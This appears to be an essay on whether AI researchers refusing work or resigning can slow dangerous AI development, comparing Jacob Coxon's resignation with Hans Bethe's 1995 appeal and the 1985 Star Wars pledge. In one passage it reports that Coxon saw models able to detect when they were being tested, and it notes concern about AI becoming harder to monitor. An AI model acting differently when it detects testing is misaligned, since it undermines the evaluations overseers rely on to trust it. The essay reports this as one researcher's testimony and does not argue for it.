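
Refusing to work on AI can make a researcher's warnings more credible, even if it does not slow the work down. When employees of an AI company say that its technology could kill everyone, they also imply that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether the warning is sincere. A researcher who gives up a large sum of money to give the same warning is easier to believe.

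Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. A Bethe-style appeal would cover this kind of work. In his resignation post, he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he wrote, but had persuaded themselves that they had to win the race because their rivals would be less responsible.

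Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising it. He kept a financial tie to the industry through his shares in OpenAI, but this hardly discredits a post that also attacked OpenAI.

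Nielsen had already made a similar argument about Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google and began warning about the technology. A cofounder of an AI company told Nielsen that Hinton did it for fame and speaking fees. Nielsen replied that Hinton had passed up the chance of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in equity, far more than he could earn from speeches.

A sacrifice of this kind is good evidence that people believe what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about what the race would lead it to do later, and about AI systems becoming harder to monitor. In his daily work, he had seen models that could detect when they were being tested. This is useful insider testimony, but his prediction about how the companies will behave is a judgement that others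 can dispute.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. Employees can evidently warn people without resigning. But both men were responding to Coxon, whose post had more than 150 million views within two days, so his departure gave their views a much larger audience.

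Coxon's request to other researchers was less definite than Bethe's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he had called on other staff to rethink their work, while Nolan reported that he had called on them to follow his lead. In the passage Nolan quotes, he asked them whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Forlini (2026), also writing in Fortune, complained that he had not told the public what to do about the danger. A weapons designer who read Bethe's letter knew which work to stop, but an AI researcher persuaded by Coxon could resign or, just as reasonably, stay and sign a petition.

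## The case against refusal, and the evidence on whether it works

### Whether someone else would do the work

An AI researcher who resigns over the dangers of the technology gives up a salary and often a large amount of stock, and the company may fill the post within weeks. The objection from replaceability is that refusing achieves little if someone else would do the work. Its strength depends largely on how many people refuse at once and how many others could replace them.

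Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each produce one unit of output. If one leaves and the company hires someone 90% as productive, output falls from 100 units to 99.9. If 40 leave and the company can find only 20 such replacements, the remaining 60 produce 60 units and the replacements produce 18, so output falls to 78. The 20 empty posts account for 20 of the 22 units lost. The average loss per departure is 0.55 units, more than five times the loss when only one researcher leaves.

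The example is simpler than real teams, where a few people may do much of the important work and newcomers improve with practice. If the people who resign join a rival, the industry as a whole may lose nothing. But the example shows how the objection can mislead. Each of the 40 could truthfully say that resigning alone would change almost nothing, and if they all reasoned that way, they would all stay.

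In an article on the hydrogen bomb for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1950) discussed the secrets that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed from the American bomb project to Moscow. Bethe thought they had saved Soviet scientists a lot of costly work. But he wrote that hardly anyone in Spain would have understood them if Fuchs had given them to that country, and that a bomb still required highly capable scientists, a determined government and a great industrial effort. A country or company with few experts cannot easily replace them, even if it has the instructions.

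### The Star Wars pledge

Ten years before Bethe's appeal, physicists organised a large-scale refusal of missile-defence funding. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The administration proposed to spend $26 billion on it over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). In May 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign against accepting the money. Signers of their petition, printed in Physics Today's *Science Board and OSTP want to dump academic pork barrel*, promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

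A year later, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included Nobel laureates such as Philip Anderson and Steven Weinberg, and majorities in 59 physics departments. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues took a similar stand in computing at Berkeley in *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

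The pledge probably did little to deprive the programme of labour. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an SDI official, said that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed and that very little SDI research was basic research. He had an interest in playing the pledge down, but the programme did rely mainly on contractors and government laboratories, so a boycott at universities was a poor way to deny it workers. SDI also had no shortage of applicants. Its office for university research received about 3,000 inquiries after it began recruiting in the spring of 1985. SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of American physics while scientists were signing the pledge.

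Scientists at industrial and national laboratories circulated a letter to Congress instead. They had little control over where their funding came from, and Physics Today noted that for some of them a pledge might be "tantamount to promising to resign". A professor could turn down an SDI grant and apply for another one. Researchers at AI companies are in the same position as the laboratory scientists, so signing a similar pledge would be a much greater sacrifice for them than it was for most of the original signers.

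The pledge's organisers were also trying to deny SDI respectability. The text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS) warned that taking part would "give legitimacy to this program" at a time when its backers were courting prestigious institutions to win over Congress. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that organisers at Princeton, where most of the physics and mathematics faculty signed, hoped to create the impression that scientists did not support SDI. That impression was broadly accurate, since 54% of physicists in a random 1986 survey called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed.

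SDI did eventually lose most of its funding. In their obituary of Bethe, *In Memoriam*, Garwin and von Hippel gave much of the credit to technical criticism by Bethe and his collaborators, who showed how Soviet forces could defeat the system. Garwin was one of those collaborators, so he was hardly a neutral judge. But other scientists also found serious technical problems. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that a study by the physicists' own professional society questioned several of the programme's basic assumptions. The Cold War was also ending. The pledge may have made Congress more willing to listen to the critics, but with so many causes, nobody can say how much it contributed to the cuts.

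The SDI boycott also caused resentment. Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about putting pressure on colleagues. Bethe's sponsors met the same difficulty in 1995.

### How far AI can replace the people who refuse

Only other physicists could replace the physicists of 1985, but AI companies may soon be able to replace researchers with AI systems. In the illustration, if AI systems could fill any number of posts at 90% of a researcher's productivity, the departure of 40 people would cut output by 4% instead of 22%.

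That stage had not arrived at Google DeepMind by October 2026, so a large walkout would still have hurt the company. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

The 88% figure does not show how many people the company needs, though. One engineer may direct dozens of changes a day, and the company might manage with far fewer engineers if it had to. Besides changing code, research involves choosing what to try and judging whether a result is real. If those tasks are harder to automate, senior researchers will keep their bargaining power longest, and a refusal that includes them will have more effect than one by the same number of other staff.

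### What exactly researchers would refuse

A nuclear warhead has one use, but a single advance in AI may improve a coding assistant, speed up drug discovery and help a safety team find faults in a model. Joy conceded in 2000 that such mixed uses would make relinquishment hard to verify, and his critics thought they made it unworkable.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that giving up whole fields of technology would deprive people of great benefits, such as new medical treatments. He thought only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and he expected the least responsible people to continue the work underground. But he accepted narrow limits, for example on nanomachines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

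The law professor John McGinnis made a related case in "Accelerating AI" (2010). He thought a worldwide ban on AI research would be almost impossible to verify and that countries that obeyed it would fall behind those that cheated. He wanted governments to fund research into safe AI instead, with panels of experts choosing the projects. His point about verification is weaker now because companies train the most advanced models in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. It still holds for the ideas behind those models, because a small group can work them out unnoticed.

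Kurzweil and McGinnis were mainly criticising bans, which, unlike resignations, need police or inspectors to enforce them. But their worry about who would be left doing the work applies to resignations too, because the people most troubled by the risks are the most likely to resign.

Signers of the Star Wars pledge refused money from one programme, so they did not have to decide which kinds of laser research were dangerous. AI researchers could draw a similar line by refusing to work for particular companies or on particular training projects, and it would be clear to everyone what counted as breaking that promise. But the promise would also rule out harmless or useful work at those companies and miss dangerous work elsewhere. Alex DeVolpi of Argonne National Laboratory saw something similar in 1986, when funding there was growing both for SDI and for projects to verify arms control agreements.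 He thought the two programmes helped each other.

Even when the target of a refusal is easy to understand, it may be too broad for most scientists. In the 1986 survey, physicists opposed deploying SDI by 62% to 23%, but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The pledge covered that research too. Many AI researchers might likewise refuse to release a dangerous system but see nothing wrong with studying how to build one.

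Researchers could refuse a narrower category of work, the automation of AI research, which the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" singled out. It is closer to the danger they fear than AI research in general is. But the tools that automate AI research are largely the ones that write ordinary software, so researchers would still have to judge which improvements to refuse to work on.

### Staying inside

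Bethe himself once rejected refusal. In his 1950 article, he argued that Americans would betray their own cause by using hydrogen bombs, and he warned that the US decision to develop them might have prompted the Soviet Union to do the same. The only valid reason he saw for having the weapon was to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack.

Bethe joined the project anyway. At first he hoped to prove that the bomb was impossible, according to Physics Today. Then, in early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe and other former opponents assumed that Soviet scientists would find it too, and he became head of the theoretical group developing it. Garwin (2006), in *The Secret Hans*, recalled that Bethe never let his wish that the bomb would fail affect his technical judgment. The test in November 1952 released almost 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima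 bomb.

Bethe later gave two reasons for working on the hydrogen bomb, which Garwin and von Hippel quote. He said that "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would", and that by being at Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament". AI researchers who stay at their companies often make similar arguments. Bethe may have been right on the first point, since Teller and Ulam made the crucial discovery. There is little sign that his presence served disarmament, at least in the case of the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 he still called its development "a calamity" and thought the government should have paused to explore an agreement with Moscow. He also did not sound fully convinced by his own explanation, since he added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

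Bethe's decades as an adviser are better evidence for staying. In 1957 he joined President Eisenhower's new science advisory committee and pressed it to study a ban on nuclear tests. That work led to talks with Soviet experts in Geneva and eventually to the 1963 treaty, which still allowed both countries to test underground. On missile defence, a panel that included Bethe and Garwin told the White House year after year that the Army's system was not ready, but President Johnson ordered a version of it in 1967.

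Bethe and Garwin then criticised the system publicly in Scientific American. Their article became the basic document of the campaign against it, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty strictly limiting such defences. Bethe had learned what was wrong with the system through his inside access, but he seems to have influenced this decision more after he took his case to the public. Public opposition also helped the physicists, and Garwin thought the programme destroyed itself because Americans did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities.

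### The dispute over Bethe's advising

The historian Benjamin Wilson sees the same career much less favourably. In a January 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argued that Bethe and Garwin kept working privately for the missile defence policy they opposed in public, according to a summary in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 5.1.26* (2026). *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a discussion of Wilson's book, reports his claim that the two men's draft for Scientific American supported the system until the magazine's editors pushed them to change it. Wilson also says Bethe and Garwin were earning money from weapons contractors at the time.

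More broadly, he told the Harvard Gazette in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that a whole group of scientific advisers always argued for more research to make better weapons and dismissed disarmament as utopian. He thinks they ended up serving forces they claimed to control, sometimes without realising it. He suspects that some of the most influential advisers of this kind now come from Silicon Valley.

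The historian Barton Bernstein called Wilson's article closer to "a litigator's brief" than to fair-minded history. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, objected that Wilson had reported a 1960 committee as saying there were valid arguments, when it had said only that there "may be valid arguments". Wilson had also quoted a 1965 report but left out its warning that deploying missile defences might harm the United States in the long run. Garwin had hidden less than Wilson implied, because in 1969 he wrote to every senator to oppose the next system, Safeguard, and said in the letter that he had helped to develop its concepts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Hans Bethe* page lists further replies by Frank von Hippel, Herbert Lin and Garwin's son Tom.

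Other evidence supports parts of both accounts. According to Time's *The ABM*, Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that the system's components were "well designed" and that he accepted using some of its missiles to protect American missile sites. His support for a limited defence was therefore no secret. However, Garwin recalled a "very lucrative" consulting job for the aerospace company Convair, on a committee that included Bethe. He did not say when this was, and being paid by a contractor does not prove that either man tailored his advice. Wilson relied partly on Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed for national security reasons, so other historians cannot currently check that material.

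Neither side disputes that Bethe gave technical help to programmes he had doubts about. Garwin remembered with some pride that his and Bethe's panel found a way to protect American warheads from the X-rays of a nuclear-armed interceptor, and that the military adopted it. An honest adviser can restrain one weapon and improve another in the same role. Wilson's case therefore doesn't depend on Bethe having been insincere, and it is more convincing without that accusation.

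### Safety researchers who stay

Safety researchers have a reason to stay that Bethe lacked in 1950. Anthropic argued in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to solve them. If the researchers most worried about the risks left, the companies would probably continue with less cautious staff. Others think they can shape a model directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character of its Claude models, despite believing that technology of this kind could well destroy humanity's future.

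Matias, a Cornell researcher who studies technology's effects on society, is suspicious of this reasoning. He compares Wilson's advisers to technologists who say that only more work on dangerous systems can protect society from them. The argument is convenient for the companies, which benefit from both the research and the public reassurance it provides. This doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that safety staff change what their employers do.

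Some of the evidence is discouraging. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. He then continued the same research at Anthropic. He evidently still thought that safety work belonged inside a leading company, but had concluded that OpenAI was the wrong one. Staying is easiest to defend for people who know in advance what would make them leave and are prepared to say publicly why they left.

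### Refusing during a race

Bethe made his appeal at 88, when the Cold War was over and the largest arsenals were shrinking. AI researchers would be refusing while their companies race to build something new. Many would lose the best-paid years of their careers or, like Coxon, unvested shares.

Bethe's situation in 1950 was much closer to that of AI researchers than his situation in 1995 was. The hydrogen bomb did not yet exist, a rival might build it first, and his skills were in demand. He declined to work on it at first, but by Garwin's account he spent about two months at Los Alamos that same year. Anyone who cites the 1995 appeal as a model for AI researchers has to account for the fact that Bethe did not keep refusing in 1950, when refusal would have required a greater sacrifice and might have mattered more.

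Bethe may have been wrong to give in. A refusal before a weapon exists can prevent more harm than one made after countries have built tens of thousands. In 1950 he believed that American decisions influenced Soviet ones, which would make restraint less futile than it looks. But Physics Today reports that, according to the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov's memoirs, Moscow would never have considered an agreement to forgo the hydrogen bomb. AI companies can at least observe much of what their competitors do, and several of their leaders have said they want to slow down together. Even so, staff at one company cannot be sure that their refusal would do anything but help a competitor.

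Refusal can bring personal hardship even to people with good prospects elsewhere. The engineer Richard Ruquist left a major Star Wars contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme freely. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988) that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career. University critics also ran some risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he was not keen to fund researchers who outspokenly rejected the department's aims.

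Researchers could pledge to stop only if enough of their colleagues did. In the earlier illustration, if the pledge took effect once 40 of the 100 had signed, the first signers would not have to resign alone for a loss of output that nobody would notice. But the pledge might never get enough signatures, and a company that learned of it could start looking for replacements.
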